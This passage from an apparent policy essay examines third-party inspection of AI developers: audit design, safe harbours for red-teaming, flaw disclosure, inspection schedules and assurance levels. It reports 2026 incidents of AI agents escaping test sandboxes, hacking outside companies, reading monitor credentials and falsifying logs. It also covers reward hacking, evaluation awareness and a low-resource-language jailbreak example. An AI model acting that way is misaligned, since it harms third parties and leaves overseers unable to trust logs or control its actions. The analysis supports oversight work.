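Governments hire slowly and seldom match the salaries of AI companies. Stein and colleagues accept that public bodies are less flexible than private ones, but they expect governments to build up expertise when the public cares about a risk. Britain provides some evidence for this, as its institute built up its technical staff within about two years of its founding in late 2023. But America's centre is much smaller, which shows that money and political will can't be taken for granted. Fees could help fund inspection. If the law set Calder's fee and the treasury collected it, Calder could not withhold it after a bad report or switch to a more lenient inspector.

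But fees cannot quickly produce experienced inspectors. A government hiring hundreds of them would have to recruit most from the same small field that staffs METR and Apollo Research. The division of labour that Stein and colleagues propose is the best response to this shortage, because a government could reserve its specialists for secret or highly intrusive tests and supervise private firms doing the rest. Better recruitment would not fix the weakness of the tests themselves, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also stresses.

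Political pressure is a more serious problem. An official who can delay Wren can also punish Calder for criticising the president, or approve the model because Calder's chief executive is a friend. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained in a letter to the Trump administration about its "unpredictable" oversight of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging national security risks. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) called the government's recent responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard. The letter also mentioned an export-control measure that the Commerce Department issued in June, according to Fortune (2026).

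Warner and Cruz disagreed about the bill, but both worried about officials having too much discretion. A statute could reduce that discretion by making the criteria public, giving the inspectorate's leaders fixed terms and letting developers appeal to a court. These protections would be incomplete, since a government could still cut the inspectorate's budget, but private inspection is also open to political influence when the state decides who gets a licence. Where officials already review models under an unpublished framework, a law with public criteria would leave them less room for favouritism.

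The remaining objection is that a state's authority mostly stops at its border. British inspectors, for example, cannot enter an office in San Francisco without permission. If one country's inspections were much stricter, Calder might move some of its work elsewhere. The EU partly avoids this problem by applying its rules to any company that sells there, wherever it trains its models. Europe is a large market to give up, but a developer can delay its European launch, and the rule does little about models the developer never sells.

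International agreement would help, and Britain has proposed a modest version. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. That order is understandable, because a country with few frontier developers gains little from a right to inspect only those on its own soil. But for now, Britain is asking other governments to support independent checks that its own institute has no legal power to carry out.

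## Opening systems to many outside examiners

Supporters of the fifth position want AI systems to be examined by academics, journalists, campaign groups and the people the systems affect. Unlike embedded inspectors, licensed auditors and civil servants, these examiners don't need anyone's authority to begin work. The developer neither chooses nor pays them, so it can't drop them after a bad report. Most see only what any customer sees, but a popular model can attract many of them, and some will ask questions its makers never considered.

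### What outsiders have found

NIST, the American government's standards institute, for example, tested commercial facial recognition systems regularly for years without measuring how their accuracy differed between ethnic groups, according to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It had the systems and expertise to do so, but missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST began measuring these differences only after an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, published an audit called Gender Shades.

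Companies' own auditors can have the same blind spot, because they tend to look for whatever worries customers and regulators. A firm that sells software to the police thinks first about what police officers want, though the people they stop may want something different.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outsiders publish about general-purpose models. They collected 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared later, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored the coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact declined over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance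 more broadly and rigorously.

The comparison may favor outsiders, because Reuel and colleagues accepted third-party papers only if they had passed peer review, and developers may run tests that they don't publish. The study also found that only developers can report authoritatively where their data came from, what a model cost, or how they treat content moderators. Interviews with developers suggested that they give such disclosures low priority unless disclosure helps sell the product or satisfies a rule.

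### Lessons from thirteen audit systems

Raji and colleagues looked for lessons in thirteen audit systems, mostly American, from fields such as medicine, finance and food. They compared how each system chooses what to audit, keeps auditors independent, gives them access, checks their qualifications and handles the results. Ten of the thirteen use third parties. In six of those, the company chooses and pays a private auditor, who must be accredited. In the other four, a regulator does the audit. All ten give the auditor some access to confidential information, which outsiders examining AI seldom get.

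| Subject of the audit | What triggers it | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can examine | Must the results be public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | Required for all | Company | Products, in a laboratory | No |
| Greenhouse gas emissions in California | Required for all | Company | Sites, emissions data, staff | Yes |
| Clinical trials | Complaints | Regulator | Sites, patient records | No |
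| Medicines already on sale | Risk or complaints | Regulator | Trials and later studies | Yes |
| Nursing homes | Required for all | Regulator | Sites, clinical records, staff and residents' views | Yes |

Raji and colleagues conclude that calling an audit "third party" guarantees very little. If a company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has few obligations afterwards, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". Their example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates and commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documents for only one HireVue assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue controlled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

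This argument is based on how audits are designed. The survey did not measure whether the four regulator-run systems catch more faults than the six in which companies buy their audits. Raji and colleagues did review research on individual features, but they acknowledge that the features may interact. For instance, good access may help only if the auditor is also independent.

### Safe harbours

To test Wren's safeguards, an outsider has to ask it for things that Calder forbids. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, pointed out that companies' rules did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to American national security. Researchers who broke the rules risked losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

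Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also report that some researchers picked tamer subjects to avoid trouble, and others shared their findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from the team's informal discussions with other researchers, so they can't show how common the problem was.

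The paper proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, Calder would promise not to sue people who test Wren in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits could decide which accounts to authorise, or that the company could let people appeal against a suspension and explain what they were doing. A workable definition from American practice is that a good-faith tester takes care to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to improve safety or security.

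In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop charging people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy may not protect someone who tests a model for racial bias, because bias is not a security flaw in the usual sense. Companies can fill part of this gap. HackerOne (2026), which runs schemes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to relax some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work.

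But the standard is voluntary and covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Even if Calder adopted it, a hospital might still threaten legal action against someone who tested its appointment service built on Wren.

The largest developers have kept tighter control, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). OpenAI chooses who joins its network of outside testers and what to ask of them. It asks some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic lets researchers publish the security flaws they find, but wants notice first to coordinate the timing.

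Researcher access programmes, which give approved outsiders credits or special permissions, have a similar weakness. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application, and say that people without connections might get no reply. Calder could use such a programme to keep its critics out without suing anyone. Voluntary promises have a poor record here. Companies pledged in the White House commitments of July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2024) judged that few had done so.

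### From discovery to repair

Suppose a linguist in Durban discovers that Wren will explain how to make a poison when asked in Zulu, though it refuses in English. Outside researchers have found similar weaknesses in real models, in languages with little training text.

The linguist repeats the test and records the date, the version of Wren and the exact wording. It may still be unclear what went wrong because, as Longpre and colleagues note, an outsider often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

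The next step is to tell Calder. Software security has a routine for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maker gets time to repair it, and the details come out afterwards. AI had no settled equivalent in October 2024, when Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, discussed the problem at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). When Carlini found a flaw, he simply wrote a paper and posted it online. It was also unclear whom to tell, because a flaw in a model affects every company that builds on it. The hospital using Wren stays exposed if the linguist tells only Calder, but the flaw will not stay secret for long if Calder tells all its customers.

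At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure, which adapts the software disclosure process to AI. It includes a fuller public description of each model, automated verification of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that changes as people find new uses for the model. The dispute process matters because AI flaws are often a matter of opinion. For example, Calder might reply that Wren's answer is in every chemistry textbook, and the linguist would then need someone other than Calder to decide.

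If Calder accepts the report, it could add a filter for such requests in Zulu within days and retrain the model later. The linguist should then try again with different wording, and perhaps in Xhosa, because the filter may block the reported question but miss similar ones. Once the fix passes these tests, the linguist can publish the finding, leaving out any prompts that still work on other companies' models.

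Follow-up tests are easy to neglect. Raji and colleagues recount that Facebook said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, but outside auditors repeatedly found that it had not. Fair-housing groups, a trade union and individual job seekers had to demand access to the advertising system as part of a legal settlement.

### Rights to data and reports of harm

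Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study large-scale risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. A national regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it doesn't choose the researchers. The right would cover Wren only if it were part of a platform or search engine that large.

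Shortly before the act became law, Raji and colleagues objected that it favoured academics. They wanted journalists, law firms and public interest groups to be eligible too. Researchers look for questions new enough to publish, whereas a tenants' group may need someone to recheck an old problem.

They also recommended a national system through which anyone could report harm from an algorithm. Medicine and aviation have long had such systems, and there is some evidence that reports from non-specialists are useful. In one study Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. Regulators could use reports about AI to decide where to send their few inspectors, or offer rewards to outsiders who investigate a product that keeps attracting complaints. Because people can't report an algorithm they don't know about, Raji and colleagues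 also want organisations to disclose publicly where they use one.

### Harms that people already suffer

METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes mostly look for catastrophic dangers, which does little for people wrongly refused a job, a loan or a welfare payment by an automated system. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

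CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. CDT thinks the law's scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Raji and colleagues had already pointed out that the city's proposal called for an "independent auditor" without explaining how to select or vet one. Compulsory audits can therefore miss everyday harms as easily as voluntary ones.

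An inspector at Calder's offices is also poorly placed to find many of them. Suppose a welfare office uses Wren to pick out claims for fraud checks. Whether the selection is fair to claimants depends on how the office instructs Wren, which records it supplies and how often its staff overrule the result. The evidence is at the welfare office, and Calder may never see it. Even the outside research that Reuel and colleagues collected is of little help with such cases, because they studied models apart from any particular use.

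Raji and colleagues recommend asking narrow questions based on existing law. For example, an auditor can test whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, and a court can act on the finding. An auditor who asks more broadly whether the platform is biased could work for years without an answer.

There is still a reasonable case for putting catastrophic risks first. A welfare office makes thousands of decisions, so an examiner with the records can find a pattern and the office can correct later decisions, whereas an engineered pandemic should be prevented before it happens even once. But the two jobs need different people, so statisticians and civil rights lawyers can examine the welfare office without taking anyone away from METR. Both kinds of work may still compete for funding and legislators' attention.

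### The limits of open scrutiny

Black-box access reveals little about a model's training or internal use, but outsiders can sometimes learn more than expected. Carlini described attacks that made a model output personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a commercial model. Companies can also provide deeper access without handing everything over. For its facial recognition tests, NIST has companies run their own models through a special interface, so it can test them without taking possession of them. But such arrangements require the developer's consent or a legal duty.

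Publishing flaws can help attackers. Coordinated disclosure reduces this danger by giving the developer time to fix the flaw before publication, but it works less well for AI than for ordinary software. A filter may stop one version of an attack and let through a slightly different one, and if Calder had published Wren's weights, it couldn't fix every copy. Defenders of disclosure can reply that attackers may find the flaw anyway, and that the hospital can't protect itself from a flaw it doesn't know about.

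Raji and colleagues favour publishing a summary and giving fuller details to people who have a good reason to see them. American accounting has a similar arrangement, in which the PCAOB does not publish certain faults it finds in an audit firm's work if the firm corrects them within 12 months. A public summary with restricted details would suit most flaws in Wren. But even a summary of a method for getting Wren to give real help with a dangerous pathogen might reveal too much, and a researcher would do better to take it privately to Calder and a government institute.

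Voluntary scrutiny is uneven, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report street problems to the city. Recent data on complaints to one agency about financial services show a similar bias, though the agency's early complaints seem, if anything, to have come more often from minority neighbourhoods. A regulator that relied on complaints about AI would need to check which groups were underrepresented and seek them out. It could also pay outsiders to examine neglected products, but then it would have to choose the examiners and the products, which is close to running an inspectorate.

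Volunteers also have no duty to come back. The linguist might confirm the repair in June and move on to another project. If Calder changed the filter in July, nobody would be obliged to test it again.

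## Whether inspection before and after release finds what a release test misses

The case for inspecting a model throughout its life assumes that serious risks arise when no outsider is testing, that they leave evidence an inspector could read, and that finding them early changes what happens next. If any of these assumptions is false, Calder could pay for years of inspection and be little safer than with one good test before each launch. The incidents of 2026 show that such risks exist and usually leave evidence, but they give much less support to the idea that finding them early prevents harm.

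### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI had at least two warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their sandbox. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. According to The Decoder, the agents attacked Hugging Face in July to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

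OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. In August, OpenAI slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026).

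The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the outside evaluator Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

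Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta blamed an error by its evaluation partner.

Of these cases, OpenAI's is the clearest evidence that serious risks arise outside the release window. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that existed only inside the company, so a test of release candidates would not have included it. Perrigo reports that Dario Amodei responded to the incident by calling for government tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, which would also have missed this model.

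The cases at Anthropic and Meta arose during safety testing, so they provide less evidence about when to inspect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, using automated tools after the tests had run. Reviewing the transcripts of these existing tests more thoroughly could have caught the problem.

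Nobody knows how common such incidents are, because the known cases come mostly from companies that looked for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, such as a model submitting sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

A release test can also go out of date after launch. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for example, gives the model a logged-in user's email address and can store facts about that user between sessions. In a study Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that such details change some of the model's answers. The changes were mostly small, and none of the break-ins described above came from an update to a product already on sale. The evidence of serious danger is therefore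 stronger for internal testing than for changes after release.

### Whether inspectors could read the evidence

Anthropic began searching 141,006 stored test runs on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. Evidence of the earliest case had been in its files since April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third, so an inspector who waited for complaints might never have heard of these cases. An inspector with access to the transcripts could have found them months earlier.

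But Anthropic's search missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Opus 4.6. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they overlooked a set of runs with internet access that included the break-in. Staff found those runs in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review therefore exposed the gap before the reviewers reported anything.

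Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, although one of the company's own models did much of the reading. Planting examples in the transcripts, as an inspector might do to test Calder's monitors, would show how much the search misses.

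Training also leaves evidence. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. Constantin reports that training at OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

Records may also be incomplete or unreliable. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the transcripts of the OpenAI incident. OpenAI's agents also read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, so an inspector could not assume that the tool's records were intact. A sensible requirement would be to keep copies of the logs where no agent can alter them.

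### Models that recognise their examiners

Tests provide weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that when Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to evaluation awareness.

Zhong and colleagues studied something narrower, whether a model changes its behaviour according to who it thinks is asking. They compared 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

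- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers;
- people with invented identities at the same organisations;
- celebrities from other fields;
- ordinary Americans.

Claude Code gave the model each user's name, email address and professional background. The model then predicted how it would act in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Each set-up had 100 items, and the correct response did not depend on who was asking.

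Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was an average of 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These differences are small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some individuals produced much larger changes. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own predicted behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

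The effect extended beyond Claude. When Zhong and colleagues told 24 models from six families that the user was Askell, 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, though the drop was statistically significant in only 16. Newer versions also mentioned the user's identity less often in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30% of cases and GLM-4.6 in 64%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, even though their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

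The study did not find a model hiding a dangerous ability, and average shifts of one or two points would not overturn a clear test result. But inspecting more often would not remove the problem, because an inspector at Calder who logs in under a famous name may get different answers from an ordinary engineer, whether the test takes place during training or a year after release. Invented names would only partly help, because tests that use them miss any behaviour that depends on recognising a real person. Inspectors could repeat a test under several identities and compare the results with logs of ordinary work, in which nobody was posing as a customer or announcing an examination.

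### A trial of inspection across the lifecycle

Nobody has yet compared frontier developers that have lifecycle inspection with similar ones that do not. The closest thing to a trial involves much more ordinary software. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a review that can take place at several points between the first idea for a system and its daily use.

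The reviewer starts with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, then interviews people in each role, from managers and developers to users and affected communities. The reviewer also examines the data, models and experimental results, and scores the system against a list of good practices. The reviewer then recommends improvements in a final report. At Calder, such a review might reveal, before any alarm sounded, that nobody had clear authority to stop a test.

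The researchers tried the process on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the process was usable in both organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that the timing of a review matters and that reviewers need some flexibility.

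Kim and colleagues tested their own process, on only two systems, and did not measure whether it reduced harm. They argue, plausibly, that faults are usually easier and cheaper to fix early, but they acknowledge that showing long-term effects would need larger and longer studies. Their definition of a third party is also loose. It requires only that the reviewer be outside the team that makes and runs the system, so another department of the same company could qualify.

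### Whether early discovery prevents harm

Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to early warnings in two cases from 2026. When Anthropic saw the notes to "the reviewer", it discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks that seemed to have caused the behaviour. OpenAI had seen models escape in late May and received the June alert, but let the evaluation continue. The company has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

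OpenAI already had the information that an inspector might have supplied. An outsider with no research deadline might have taken the alert more seriously, but could not have stopped the evaluation without some power over the company. Finding a problem early gives a company the chance to prevent harm, but whether it acts depends on its rules and incentives.

### How often to inspect

Suppose Calder weakens one of its monitors and inspectors visit every *T* months. If the change is equally likely to happen at any time between visits, it goes unseen for *T*/2 months on average, or six months with annual visits and six weeks with quarterly ones.

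The calculation assumes that inspectors notice the change on their next visit. If they notice it with probability *p* on each visit, the average delay is *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). With quarterly visits and a 50% chance of noticing, the delay averages four and a half months. Doubling the number of visits shortens the delay by less than expected if the inspectors keep missing the same thing.

In OpenAI's timeline, nearly seven weeks passed between the first sign of trouble in late May and the attack in mid-July. An inspector with no special reason to visit then would have had about an even chance of arriving during those weeks if visits were quarterly, and about a one in seven chance if they were annual.

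If a fault comes and goes, appearing on 10% of days, an inspector who visits once at random has a 90% chance of missing it. The chance of catching it in *n* independent visits is 1 − 0.9^*n*. That is 34% for four visits and 72% for 12, and it takes 29 visits to reach 95%.

| Arrangement | Average time before inspectors can see a lasting change | Chance in one year of seeing a fault that shows on 10% of days |
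|---|---|---|
| One visit a year | 6 months | 10% |
| A visit every three months | 1.5 months | 34%, or less if the company prepares |
| One surprise visit in each quarter | 1.75 months | 34% |
| A visit every month | 0.5 months | 72%, or less if the company prepares |
| Visits after agreed events | Depends on what the company notices and reports | Depends on what the company notices and reports |
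| Continuous presence | Potentially days or less | Close to 100% if inspectors or their tools examine every day's activity |

With complete logs, an inspector who arrives in March can see what happened in January, so even four visits may be enough to find a fault that leaves a trace. Calder still needs frequent inspection if it wants to stop the fault quickly, but logs are likely to be a better first investment than extra visits.

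Surprise visits are most useful for conduct that a company can temporarily improve. If Calder could hide the fault on half the days it would normally appear, the chance of catching it in four announced visits would fall from 34% to about 19%. Choosing one random date in each quarter prevents this and, as the table shows, adds only about a week to the average delay. But surprise adds little when the evidence is logs that the company cannot alter.

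Event-triggered inspection saves effort by sending inspectors where something has already gone wrong. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply. This would not have helped with Anthropic's January case while nobody knew about it, but it could have helped at OpenAI if the 27 June alert had counted as a trigger. Companies and inspectors should therefore agree on triggers that require no judgement about severity, such as any alert that a model has reached an outside network. Otherwise, the staff who dismiss an alert also decide whether inspectors hear about it.

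Continuous inspection has the shortest delay and costs the most. At the British institute's maximum of £660,000 per technical employee, a permanent team of six would cost about £4 million a year, while the same team visiting for two weeks each quarter would cost about £600,000. No schedule of visits could have kept up with an attack that did most of its damage in 13 hours. Only automatic monitors can react that fast. Anthropic now has one that, when a model tries to escape its test environment, can block the attempt, end the task and alert a person. Human inspectors would still have to check that such monitors work. Combining continuous software monitoring, quarterly visits and automatic triggers would probably provide much of the benefit of a permanent team at lower cost.

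### When a finding should expire

An inspector's conclusion should come with conditions that end it. Suppose Pell, the audit firm, finds in March that Calder's monitoring of Wren is adequate. Its report could state that the finding lasts until September, or until one of these happens, if sooner:

- Calder trains Wren further or replaces it with a new model;
- Wren gets new tools, wider permissions or access to the internet;
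- Calder changes the monitors or the rules for responding to alarms;
- a serious incident suggests that the monitoring failed.

The date of an inspection doesn't by itself show whether the findings still apply. If important changes come at random, once every two months on average, the chance that none has happened is 61% after one month, 22% after three, and about 0.25% after a year. An annual audit, such as Illinois will require, could therefore describe a system that has changed several times since the auditors inspected it.

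Changes can also make an old finding too harsh. In the month after Anthropic reported its first three incidents, it added real-time monitoring, moved high-risk test environments to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to follow new rules. A critical report from early July would have needed rechecking by September.

The conditions have to be specific. If every small change cancelled a finding, Pell would never finish its work, but if only "major" changes counted, Calder would be tempted to call its changes minor. The best arrangement is for Calder to report every change on an agreed list, and for Pell to decide which parts of the audit it must repeat.

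### The case against inspecting more

Developers rightly object that a finding from training may describe a version that nobody will ever use, as with the three days of training that Anthropic discarded. Models also behaved differently in the company's three incidents. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, whereas the newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases that were not a controlled experiment, but the differences do suggest caution in predicting one model's behaviour from another's. Inspectors who examine checkpoints should still test the version that people will use before judging whether it is safe.

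The same money might do more good if the company spent it on its own engineers. In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, far more people than any inspection team has had, to work on security, reliability and privacy, and they made many improvements. But Anthropic says the wider effort missed weaknesses in its evaluations, especially in those run by third parties. Outside inspectors might have missed them too, but they would have had a reason to examine work that the company's teams had overlooked.

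More findings can also overwhelm the people who handle them. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them. It froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. In a situation like this, an inspector may do more good by getting the five worst problems fixed than by reporting a hundred more.

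Testing can itself cause harm. All four of Anthropic's break-ins involved models with reduced safeguards, in tests built by the same outside partner. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep models with reduced safeguards off the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may do, and monitor it in real time. Every extra test of a powerful model without its usual safeguards needs the same precautions, whoever runs it.

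## How much an inspector must see, and whether it can be shown safely

An inspector could visit Calder every week and still learn little if Calder showed only a chat window. More access lets the inspector draw firmer conclusions, but it also means that a thief, a rival or a court could obtain more of Calder's secrets.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes but would probably miss deliberate fraud. Audits at the upper two are meant to catch both. The costs below are rough estimates.

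| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; chain of thought; an overview of safeguards; written statements from the company | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing power, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
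| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; all training data; full accounts of computing power; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and sites at short notice | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the system's designers |

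At AAL-1, the audit firm Pell would run its own tests on Wren and read what Calder gave it. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that Wren can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Pell would notice an obvious gap in the safeguards but would miss an ability that only very skilful prompting brings out.

At AAL-2, Pell would also repeat some of Calder's own tests, remove Wren's safeguards to see how the underlying model behaved, and use statistical tests to check that the model it examined was the one on sale. Pell could then catch careless work and cherry-picked results. A typical conclusion would be that Calder followed its approval procedure for a particular launch.

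Auditors at AAL-3 would follow training runs and launches as they happened, and someone other than Calder would pay them. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that Calder will cheat if it can. Several independent teams would make surprise visits, take apart some of the chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reported hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from arms control and think it might one day help verify an agreement between America and China.

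In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets, and guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The embedded assessments announced since then have some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal logs and conversations with staff, but most cover only a narrow part of one company's work. None gives inspectors the right to examine whatever they like, so AAL-3 is still some way off.

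### One claim at each level

Suppose Calder states that no unreleased model exceeded its approved permissions between January and June. One proven breach would refute this, whatever level of access Pell has. If Pell finds no breach, how strongly that supports Calder's statement depends on the level of access.

At AAL-1, Pell could read the rules on permissions, ask an executive to sign a statement that nobody had broken the rules, and test whether a copy of the model would exceed its permissions when given the chance. If the model stayed within its permissions, Pell could report only that it had found nothing to contradict Calder. It would not know whether Calder had another unreleased model.

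At AAL-2, Pell could compare the permissions that Calder approved with logs of what its models did. Suppose the models ran a million sessions and Pell checked 3,000 at random. If a share *f* of all sessions contained a breach, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *f*)^3000, which is about 5% when *f* is one in a thousand. If Pell found no breaches, it could therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one session in a thousand contained one. Nearly 1,000 sessions could still contain breaches, so Pell would do better to add a second sample, drawn from the sessions in which a model could reach passwords, model weights or the internet.

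Pell would also have to test the logs. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents learned to falsify the record of their commands during the Hugging Face incident, and that this affected about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research reviewed. In its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from a different program, so the monitors ignored it. The monitors also missed the work of subagents, the helpers an agent starts. An auditor who accepted a sample of monitored sessions without testing the logs would have missed these problems.

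At AAL-3, Pell could search every session and check that Calder's list of models was complete. It would total the work done by Calder's chips and compare that with the jobs Calder had declared. A large gap might point to a secret training run. But using a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a short unauthorised session could be too small to notice in the total. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect fairly small hidden jobs only at AAL-4. Pell could then support the claim even if Calder had tried to deceive it.

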